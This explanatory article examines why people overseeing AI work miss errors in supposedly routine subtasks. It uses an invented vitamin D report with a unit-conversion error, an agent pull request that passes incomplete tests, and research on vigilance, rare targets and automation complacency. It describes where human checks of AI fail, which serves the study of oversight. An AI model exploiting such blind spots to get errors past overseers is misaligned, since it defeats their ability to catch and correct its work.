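# Where human oversight lapses when AI handles the supposedly mechanical parts of a task

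## What does it mean for oversight to lapse on the mechanical parts of a task?

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's work and can correct it, reject it or stop the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a control and safety layer, and note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Overseers can seldom check everything, so it is natural to read closely whatever seems to need judgement and skip whatever seems routine, such as copying figures, converting units or formatting references. Oversight lapses when a part they skipped carried more risk than they thought.

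### A report in six subtasks

Suppose a public health officer must decide whether to pay for vitamin D supplements in the region's care homes. She asks an AI system to find the published surveys of residents' blood levels and write a report with a recommendation. Such uses are now common. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI-assisted literature screening may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings.

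The officer has one hour to check the report before it goes to her director. The minutes below are invented, but few managers would call dividing the hour this way negligent.

| Subtask | What the AI system does | Minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Finds surveys and discards irrelevant ones | 8 |
| Extracting figures | Copies each survey's average blood level into a table | 4 |
| Converting units | Puts all the averages into one unit | 0 |
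| Analysing | Combines the averages and compares the result with a cut-off | 18 |
| Arguing a conclusion | Recommends for or against supplements | 25 |
| Compiling references | Lists the sources in a standard format | 5 |

Her reasons are sensible enough. She can recognize a weak argument, and she will have to defend the recommendation in person, but nobody has ever asked her to defend a division calculation.

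The division matters here, though, because some laboratories report vitamin D in nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) and others in nanomoles per litre (nmol/L). One ng/mL equals 2.5 nmol/L, according to the CDC's *National Report on Biochemical Indicators of Diet and Nutrition* (2026). The NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *Vitamin D* fact sheet says experts generally consider 20 ng/mL (50 nmol/L) or more adequate for a healthy person. The officer adopts 20 ng/mL as her cut-off, so the region will pay for supplements if the average across the surveys falls below it.

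Say the AI system finds ten surveys of equal size. Four of them give an average of 17 ng/mL. The other six give an average of 40 nmol/L, which is 16 ng/mL. The correct overall figure is

(4 × 17 + 6 × 16) / 10 = 16.4 ng/mL,

and the region should pay. If the AI system instead copies the six 40s across as though they were already in ng/mL, the sum becomes

(4 × 17 + 6 × 40) / 10 = 30.8 ng/mL,

and the report recommends against supplements. It does not even take six mistakes. With two surveys wrong, the average comes to 21.2 and the recommendation still flips. With only one wrong it comes to 18.8, and the recommendation survives.

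Nothing in the finished report would look odd. A level of 40 ng/mL is 100 nmol/L, well above the adequacy line and below the 125 nmol/L at which experts begin to worry about excess. This is a silent error, one that triggers no visible failure such as a warning or a failed test. The officer could spend her whole hour checking the argument and find no fault, because the reasoning from 30.8 to "no supplements needed" is sound.

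### Oversight, scrutiny and the word "mechanical"

Oversight requires more than checking. Gaube and colleagues define it as a deliberate human activity of monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. They add that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. They also count available time among the organisational factors that decide whether oversight works. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The officer meets most of these conditions. She can reject the report, she wants it to be right, and she is free to open the original surveys. But she lacks knowledge of one part of the work because she never looked at it.

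A subtask is part of a larger task that someone can do, and in principle check, separately. For example, the officer can check the unit conversions without judging the argument. A subtask is mechanical, or routine, if the overseer believes it needs no judgement, though that belief may be wrong.

Unit conversion may seem mechanical, but choosing the right arithmetic takes some knowledge of chemistry or statistics, even when the arithmetic itself is trivial. Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar that some laboratories give as a percentage and others in mmol/mol. *Factors Affecting the Treatment Heterogeneity of PPARγ and Pan-PPAR Agonists*, a review of diabetes drugs, converts an average to a percentage by multiplying it by 0.09148 and then adding 2.152, so that 53 mmol/mol becomes 7.0%. A standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is, needs only the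 multiplication, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the uncertainty. Anyone who put a standard error of 2 through the full formula would get about 2.3 instead of 0.18. A similar mistake is possible with blood fats. To convert milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of high-intensity interval training on body composition*, divided cholesterol figures by 38.67 but triglyceride figures by 88.57, because the molecules differ in weight. Two of the reviewers cross-checked the conversions.

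Time and attention count as scrutiny only if they are spent in a way that could reveal an error. If the officer reads down the column of converted averages and sees 17, 17, 40, 40, she has spent time on the conversions, but she cannot tell from that column alone whether 40 is a mistake or the average for a well-nourished care home. She could find out in a minute by opening the survey and comparing its unit with the one in the table.

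### When checking less is a lapse

Oversight lapses when a subtask gets less scrutiny than its actual risk warrants and the overseer does not realise it. How much scrutiny is warranted depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how much work the check would take. One cause of lapses is what psychologists call automation complacency, in which people check an automated process less than its reliability warrants, typically while busy with other work.

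Light checking is often not a lapse. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) gives the example of someone looking for a pepper grinder in a familiar kitchen. Searching the floor would be foolish because the grinder is almost never there. Skipping the floor will occasionally make the search fail, but it is still a reasonable way to search. The paper adds that expert readers of medical images tend to look at less of the image as their skill grows.

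The officer could be in a similar position. Perhaps a colleague has shown her that a small program does the conversions, that it rejects any figure without a unit label, and that it gave correct answers on a hundred known cases. If she doesn't check the conversions, her decision is justified, even if the program later makes a mistake. Or perhaps she suspects the conversions are wrong, runs out of time, and writes "units not checked" on the cover. The report has had too little scrutiny, but she and her director both know it, and the director can delay the decision or have someone else check the units.

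In the version that counts as a lapse, it never occurs to her that the conversions could be wrong. This would be a lapse even if every conversion turned out to be correct, because she would only have been lucky. We therefore can't tell from the outcome whether oversight lapsed. We have to know what the overseer believed about the subtask and what grounds she had for believing it.

### Three ways an error gets through

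An error can reach the final report because nobody looked at it, somebody looked without noticing it, or somebody saw the evidence and misread it. This distinction comes from radiology, where, as Wu and Wolfe describe, Kundel and colleagues recorded clinicians' eye movements over chest x-rays and sorted the missed findings into three types. In a *search error*, the eyes never land on the abnormal spot. In a *recognition error*, they land on it briefly and move on. In a *decision error*, they linger or return, which suggests that the spot drew attention, but the clinician does not report it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine used a gaze length of 600 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors.

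All three could happen to the officer. She might never open the conversion table. She might open it and, already thinking about the analysis, scroll past a row with "40 nmol/L" in the source column and "40 ng/mL" in the next. Or she might stop at that row, wonder why these care homes have more than twice the vitamin D of the others, and decide they must be in a sunnier country.

The final report is identical in each case, so readers can't tell from its wrong number what happened. But the remedies differ. More time, or an instruction to open the table, would help an officer who never looked. Neither would do much for one who scrolled past the row, though a display that put mismatched units in red might help. An officer who explained the discrepancy away needed to know what blood level is plausible, or to have a colleague who did.

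Only some of this counts as a lapse. If the officer never looked at the conversions, they plainly got too little scrutiny. Scrolling past them is usually a lapse too, because time spent on the table counts as scrutiny only if the officer paid enough attention to have been able to spot the error. But if she stopped, thought and reached the wrong answer, she did scrutinise the conversions. She made an error of judgement about work that she had, at least briefly, stopped treating as mechanical.

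### Agents and pull requests

The officer could inspect any of the six subtasks described so far, but the work is often less clearly divided when an AI agent does it. The United Nations panel defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. For the vitamin D report, an agent might query several databases, download dozens of papers, write a short program to read their tables, run it, fix it when it crashes and run it again. One subtask in the table above may then involve a hundred small actions. The officer may see only the finished report, or a log of actions longer than the report itself.

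The standard way for software teams to check such work is through a pull request. GitHub, which hosts software projects, describes this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the code) into another. Colleagues can read and discuss the changes line by line, automated tests run against them, and somebody merges them once the required reviews and checks are complete.

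Suppose the health office keeps its conversion program in a shared project, and an agent opens a pull request that changes how the program reads column headings. The tests confirm that 40 nmol/L still becomes 16 ng/mL. The new code treats a column with no unit in its heading as ng/mL, but no test covers that case, so every automated check passes. A reviewer who takes the passing checks as proof that the routine part is correct will merge the error, which will affect this report and every later one.

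### Four claims in one

The general claim, that people neglect the mechanical parts of AI-assisted work and let serious errors through, bundles together four statements. Each could be false while the others are true:

- Overseers give less scrutiny to the subtasks that they believe are routine.
- Errors occur in those subtasks.
- Some of those errors matter, in that they change a conclusion, a decision or an outcome.
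- Checking those subtasks would have been worth the cost.

Testing whether overseers check routine parts less requires a record of how they spent their time and attention. Their own reports of how careful they were cannot replace this record, because an overseer who has lapsed does not, by definition, know it. Even a clear result would not show whether the overseers were wrong to check less, since the routine parts may really have been safer.

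It is hard to know whether the neglected parts contain errors, because people find errors where they look for them. If the health office has no record of a faulty unit conversion, its conversions may be excellent, or nobody may have ever compared one with its source. The only way to find out is to go back and check the neglected parts, either all of them or a random sample.

A real error can also change little. The vitamin D recommendation still held when one survey was wrong, but not when two were. Real cases can be harder to judge, because people disagree about what the conclusion was. A group of researchers estimated that users of black plastic kitchen utensils might take in 34,700 nanograms of a flame retardant a day. They compared this with an official reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, scaled to a 60-kilogram adult. They got 42,000 instead of 420,000, as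 Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* recounts. Joe Schwarcz of McGill University, who found the mistake, pointed out that the exposure was therefore only about a tenth of the reference dose. In the Los Angeles Times (2024), the co-author Megan Liu said that the error did not affect the study's findings, conclusions or recommendations. The mistake did not change the measurements of the chemicals, and Schwarcz agreed that such products should contain no flame retardants. But readers who mainly wanted to know whether they were close to the limit got the wrong answer.

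*‘Common error’ behind retractions of blood pressure supplementation papers* (NutraIngredients, 2020) describes an unambiguous case. Two papers on supplements and blood pressure pooled the results of earlier trials, and for some of those trials the researchers entered standard errors where the calculation called for standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary, and the standard error is that figure divided by the square root of the number of people. For a group of 100 people, the number entered would be ten times too small. The simplest pooling method weights each trial by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, so a trial with this mistake in every group of 100 would get a hundred times its proper weight. The authors retracted both papers and said that the errors undermined their conclusions.

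Comparing ten units with ten surveys might take the officer ten minutes. That would have been worthwhile for this report, but she could not have known so in advance, and she would have to spend the same ten minutes on every report whose conversions were fine. The time would most likely come from the 25 minutes that she spends on the argument, where she might have caught something worse.

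## Why do people miss errors in work that a reliable machine does?

Long before AI was used to write reports, psychologists identified three reasons people miss errors when monitoring something that rarely goes wrong, such as a radar screen or an autopilot. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. The second is the prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The third is automation complacency, or checking a machine too little, which was described earlier as a cause of lapses.

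The vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect and complacency have different causes, but a reliable machine tends to produce all three at once, because watching it is dull, its errors are rare, and people fill the time it saves with something else. Suppose the public health officer misses a wrong unit. This is the vigilance decrement if she misses it in her fiftieth minute of checking but would have caught it in her fifth. It is the prevalence effect if she misses it because hardly any conversion she has ever checked was wrong. It is complacency if she misses it because she is working on the argument, and would have caught it with nothing else to do.

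### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that marked German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to stay alert, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

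*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes Mackworth's Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The break restored accuracy completely.

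Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. He had some of them wait for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. He told others to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. Perhaps the telephone call worked because it interrupted the watch, regardless of the message. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, counts the call as an interruption and notes that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

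*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) reviews two opposing families of theory about why attention fades during monitoring tasks. According to overload theories, watching for a faint signal exhausts a limited supply of mental resources. In support of this, the decline in attention tends to be larger when the task is harder, and lack of sleep makes it worse. According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that people disengage and their minds wander. In support of this, people have sometimes done worse at an undemanding monitoring task than at two tasks together, they report more off-task thoughts as time goes on, and they do better when the task is more varied. One experiment found a pronounced decline under both low and high mental load but none under an intermediate load. That would make both families of theory partly right, but the result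 does not always replicate.

Other theories don't assume that people run out of mental capacity. On the resource-control account, people have as much capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but they lose control over how it is used, and it returns to mind-wandering, the mind's default state. On the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against that of whatever else they could be doing. Hemmerich and colleagues say that the resource-control account has some initial support but few tests.

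Automation may make people's minds wander more. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) had people steer an aircraft round obstacles on a radar screen for 45 minutes and, on another day, watch an automated system do the same thing. About every two minutes, participants filled in a questionnaire about where their attention was. There was no significant difference in the first half of the session, but in the second half the median rate of mind-wandering was 80% with automation and 40% without. The experiment had only six participants, though, and the paper cites an earlier study of pilots in which Casner and Schooler found no significant link between the level of automation and mind-wandering.

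A third explanation is that watchers still notice the signals but become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates this reluctance from a loss of sensitivity, which is the ability to tell signals from everything else. It does so by counting false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

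where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. In the invented figures below, a watcher starts by catching 84% of signals and half an hour later catches 69%.

| State of the watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
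| Later, if less able to tell signals apart | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, if not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

The hit rate alone cannot distinguish the three later states. Even d′ can mislead, because the watcher described in the bottom row sees as well as ever when looking, but the formula still gives a lower sensitivity.

Researchers have argued over these possibilities for sixty years, and *The vigilance decrement* reviews the dispute in detail. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found growing reluctance, while Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only if events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that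 most modern tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. If false alarms start near zero, they cannot fall much further, so growing reluctance looks like a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures and mixed in the names of other creatures, which were tempting enough to produce a measurable number of false alarms. When they compared only the targets and these tempting wrong answers, they found a growing reluctance to respond and no loss of sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found evidence of reluctance, lower sensitivity and moments of complete inattention. When other researchers applied that method to a larger set of data, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the inattention remained. Growing reluctance now has the firmest support, though according to the review,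 sensitivity may still decline in some kinds of watch.

Reluctance may even be a sensible response. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that watchers at first overestimate how often signals occur, then gradually bring their reports into line with the true rate. On this account, they report less because they have learned that there is little to report, not because they are tired.

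It is less clear how much the decrement matters outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss criticism from Hancock, who regards the decrement largely as a product of experiments that force people to monitor something they don't care about. They reply that it also appears in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance, but they mention a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline. According to a research report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, an early critic named Elliott said that the usual decrement never appeared in close simulations of radar and sonar search. The National Academies report that Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours and saw little or no decrement, although these people missed many signals throughout.

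### The prevalence effect

Studies of the vigilance decrement compare the same person's performance early and late in a watch. In prevalence studies, people search for the same thing when it is common and when it is rare, and their performance can differ even without a long watch.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures of other objects, somewhat as in an airport x-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

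*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises two ways people search differently when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before they say that a target is present, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. In the terms of the x-ray studies described earlier, demanding more evidence causes decision errors, and giving up sooner causes search errors.

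Haste accounts for some of the laboratory result. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm, and they can catch some of their mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, found that people searching more realistic images of baggage still often missed some types of rare targets when they could correct their answers.

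The effect also seems to occur in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, as *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports. Six radiologists then read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The second group also knew they were taking part in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference, but the gap is close to the one in the laboratory.

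People may be more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, even if targets as a whole are fairly common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer might likewise catch most of an AI system's errors, including nearly all its clumsy sentences and weak arguments, but miss nearly every wrong unit of measurement if those errors are very rare.

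A more reliable machine can still leave far fewer errors, even though the person checking it misses a larger share of them. Suppose that the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured apply to a person checking 100 conversions. If the machine gets 50 wrong, she misses 7% of the errors, and 3.5 remain on average. If it gets one wrong, she misses it 30% of the time, and 0.3 remain on average. The danger is that someone tests her on material full of mistakes, sees that she catches 93% of them, and assumes that she will do as well when mistakes are rare.

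Expectations can also persist after the conditions that created them change. The National Academies describe several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them than people who had practised with rare ones, however common signals were in the later test. In other experiments, where signals could appear in several places, people concentrated on the most likely ones.

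### Automation complacency

In the experiments so far, watching or searching was usually the person's only job. An overseer typically has other work to do, and people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 24 people on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and handled malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and step in when the routine missed one. Its reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56% for half of the participants, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the other half.

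People detected 82% of an automated routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The routine was about equally reliable on average in both conditions, so the constancy must have made the difference. The effect appeared after about 20 minutes.

The researchers then had 16 more people do nothing but watch the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently whether or not the machine's reliability was constant. So the failures were easy enough to see, and half an hour was not too long to keep watching for them. People missed failures when the machine's reliability was constant and they had other work to do at the same time.

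In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them while they did the manual tasks. People whose automation had constant reliability still monitored the gauges poorly.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, presents a model of where people look that helps to explain this. The chance of looking at a given place depends on four things:

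P(looking) = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much a place catches the eye, effort is the work of getting there, expectancy is how often something happens there, and value is how much it matters to the task. A reliable machine lowers expectancy. Almost all of these factors make the officer less likely to check her unit conversions. They don't stand out, she would have to open another document to check them, and she has never seen one go wrong. Their value is high, but that would only prompt her to check if she realised it.

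Aviation records fit the experiments. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992. People lost track of the situation most often by failing to monitor, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Such reports do not show how often pilots were just as distracted and nothing happened.

A low detection rate alone does not prove complacency, because someone who checked a reliable machine as often as its reliability warranted would also miss some failures.

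### Checking too little and looking without noticing

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) directly measured how thoroughly people check an automated aid's diagnoses. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open other displays to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each one, so they could compare what the students checked with what they needed to check.

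The students generally checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 followed it. These five had been among the least thorough checkers, but most of the others had also skipped some of the necessary readings without making this mistake. During training, the researchers had let half of the students see the aid fail and had only warned the rest that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked more, but even they did not check everything.

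Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act when the machine gives no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying task with the same accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

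People can miss a decision aid's errors even when they open the right displays. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people followed wrong advice in three ways. Some had not checked all of the necessary readings. Some had checked them and seen that they contradicted the aid, but discounted them. Others had opened every reading they needed but not taken in the contradiction, which the researchers call looking but not seeing.

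This resembles the distinction between search, decision and recognition errors in radiology. It also means that counting clicks is a poor way to measure oversight, because a log can show that the officer opened the original survey but not that she noticed its unit.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argues that attention is central to both.

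1. Features of the person, the machine and the situation make someone more or less prone to complacency. On the machine's side, what counts is how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the task it takes over. Workload and competing tasks matter too. So do a person's experience, fatigue and attitude to technology. In an experiment with 40 students that Gawron describes, those who scored above the median on a questionnaire about such attitudes did worse at monitoring an automated system.
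2. This tendency changes how the person distributes attention. They look at the machine's raw data less often, or look without thinking about what they see.
3. They therefore know less about what is really going on. Usually nothing comes of this, because the machine is right.
4. If the machine is wrong, the person may fail to act when they should, or may act on its bad advice.
5. The outcome feeds back into the first step. Each time that somebody skips a check and suffers no harm, they learn that skipping is safe, and check less next time. If they discover a failure, they become more careful.

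The feedback matters most for people who oversee a reliable machine, because it encourages them to check less far more often than it encourages them to check more. Manzey and colleagues found in 2012 that a failure changes people's checking more than a period of reliable service does, which partly offsets this imbalance. The size of the offset must depend on how rare failures are and whether anyone finds out about them.

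Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system that sometimes broke down. A third of the pilots who took part kept using it the whole time it was failing.

The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the feedback loop, because people learn not to check a machine as they spend more hours watching it work. The review makes a stronger claim about automation bias, which is that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That may be too sweeping, since the students whom Bahner and colleagues exposed to failures did check more. But the researchers did not show that those students were any less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

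### Stages and degrees of automation

So far "the machine" has been one thing, but it matters which part of a job it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. Gathering information, such as finding the surveys of vitamin D levels.
2. Analysing it, such as putting the averages into one unit and combining them.
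3. Deciding what to do, such as recommending for or against supplements.
4. Acting, such as placing the order.

At each stage the machine can do more or less. An aid that warns pilots of possible collisions can display all nearby aircraft or only the most dangerous one, and it can suggest several manoeuvres or tell the pilot to climb. Wickens calls the combination of stage and level the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages or does more at any one of them.

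Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation helps more while the machine works and hurts more when it fails, especially the first time. He compares it to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. People who leave the decisions to a machine look less at the process behind them, remember less because they no longer perform the actions themselves, and lose the skill to take over as the years pass. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled the experiments that had varied the degree of automation. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and performance after a failure got worse. Awareness of the situation also declined, though Wickens points out that this effect was weak and that the correlation does not establish cause.

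An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, shows the trade-off. Participants steered the arm past obstacles by hand, with an orange line on the screen to guide them, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. Several hours of practice and six flawless trials came before a seventh trial, in which wrong coordinates led the arm into a table. The researchers had also disabled the proximity warning. Participants with the autopilot were the fastest and most accurate when the coordinates were right, but did worst when they were wrong. Those with only the orange line got part of the benefit with very little downside.

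The officer's case doesn't fit this neatly. The error in her report arises at the second stage, analysis, where the experiment suggests automation is relatively safe. But the people with the orange line still had to move the arm themselves, so they kept looking at where it was going. Her AI system also carries out the third stage by giving her a recommendation, so she doesn't need to handle the conversions herself.

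Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant control room and did not find it. They argued that the field had generalised too readily from simple laboratory tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the claim properly.

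A study that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. But control-room operators also have long training, written procedures and many independent instruments, any of which could give them protection that a student using a joystick lacks. Manzey and colleagues also found complacency and automation bias at every degree of automation they tested, and neither increased with the degree of automation. However, people who had used the most highly automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work.

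Even Wickens thinks the trade-off can be reduced. He describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, so they could see for themselves what a recommended climb would do. The first failure harmed these participants' performance much less, and they also did slightly better when the aid was right.

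### From simulators to AI output

Unlike someone watching a gauge, the officer reading an AI system's report can set her own pace, go back a page, and take a break. Hemmerich and colleagues note that control over pace and periods of rest both help people stay vigilant. The vigilance decrement therefore probably explains little of what goes wrong in an hour with a single document. It should matter more for someone who spends an afternoon watching an agent's actions scroll past, or who reads the fortieth report of the day.

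The prevalence effect should carry over wherever an AI system's errors are rare, but most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures. An overseer often doesn't know what form an error will take, unlike someone looking for a gun in a suitcase, and "40 ng/mL" doesn't look wrong in itself. This could make rare errors even harder to catch than the rare targets in the experiments, though that is a guess.

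Complacency seems likely to carry over most directly to overseeing AI, because an overseer usually has something else to do and the AI system usually gets the routine parts right. Experiments on AI assistance also suggest this. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) had 181 professional recruiters judge job applications, some of them with help from an AI system whose quality they knew. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one. The better system produced worse results overall, unlike in the arithmetic about prevalence above, because people relied on it for more than it could do.

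*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far expertise protects people against bad advice from AI. In the study, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

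The recruiters and radiologists in these two experiments knew they were making judgements rather than doing mechanical work, and they had the case in front of them. If people defer to a machine even then, there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with mechanical work such as unit conversions.

People probably miss more errors in offices than in simulators because office errors are harder to discover. In the simulators, anyone who looked could usually see a failure, such as a gauge leaving its normal range or an arm hitting a table. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, discovering a failure makes people careful again. But a wrong unit in a vitamin D report may never be discovered. The region declines to buy the supplements, nobody traces the decision back to the conversion error, and the officer counts the report as one more that the AI system got right.

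## When is it reasonable to check the routine parts less?

The public health officer has one hour for a six-part report, so some parts will get less time than others. The experiments on vigilance, rare targets and complacency help explain how people miss errors, but they don't show how much checking each part deserves. Engineers and psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s, mostly for people who watch instruments. By their accounts, it is often right to check some parts less than others.

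### How often to look at a dial

The psychologist John Senders used a result from communications engineering to work out how often someone monitoring several dials needs to look at each one. Regular samples can capture a signal only if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest movement repeats. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds.

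*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Looks per second rose almost in a straight line with W, at 0.05 + 2.44W, close to the prediction. In later experiments with six dials, two of which barely moved, the line flattened to 0.18 + 0.61W. On that line, people looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theory required and at the fastest about half as often. One possible reason is that they forgot what the slow dials had shown.

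Eisma and his co-authors repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and got similar results. They also tracked people's eyes and recorded where each pointer was at each look. People's chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, so they didn't look at fixed intervals. This makes sense because a pointer close to its limit should be checked again sooner.

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) already allowed for this in its theory. After each look, the observer grows less certain of the reading, because the dial may have changed and memory fades. The observer should look again once the chance that the dial has left its limits passes a threshold, which depends on the effort of looking and the consequences of a reading outside the limits. The researchers also warned that the simple 2W rule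 had fitted the early data partly because the size of deviation that mattered was the same on every dial.

Carbonell pointed out that looking at one instrument means postponing the rest, so the best one to look at is the one with the highest risk, meaning the probability of trouble since the last look combined with how serious that trouble would be. Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks for the best overall result, if each look allows a better setting of the controls. A new reading is worth taking only if it is likely to improve the next decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes.

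People don't always check too little by these standards. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly disturbed signal and found them reluctant to predict far ahead, even when doing so was optimal.

By the same reasoning, the officer should look less often at a conversion program that has not changed since last month than at a recommendation that is new in every report.

### What complacency is measured against

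In 2000, Moray and Inagaki used this reasoning to criticise research on complacency. Even someone who checks on the best possible schedule will miss some failures, so to show complacency, a researcher has to work out that schedule and then show that the person checked less than it required. They add that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

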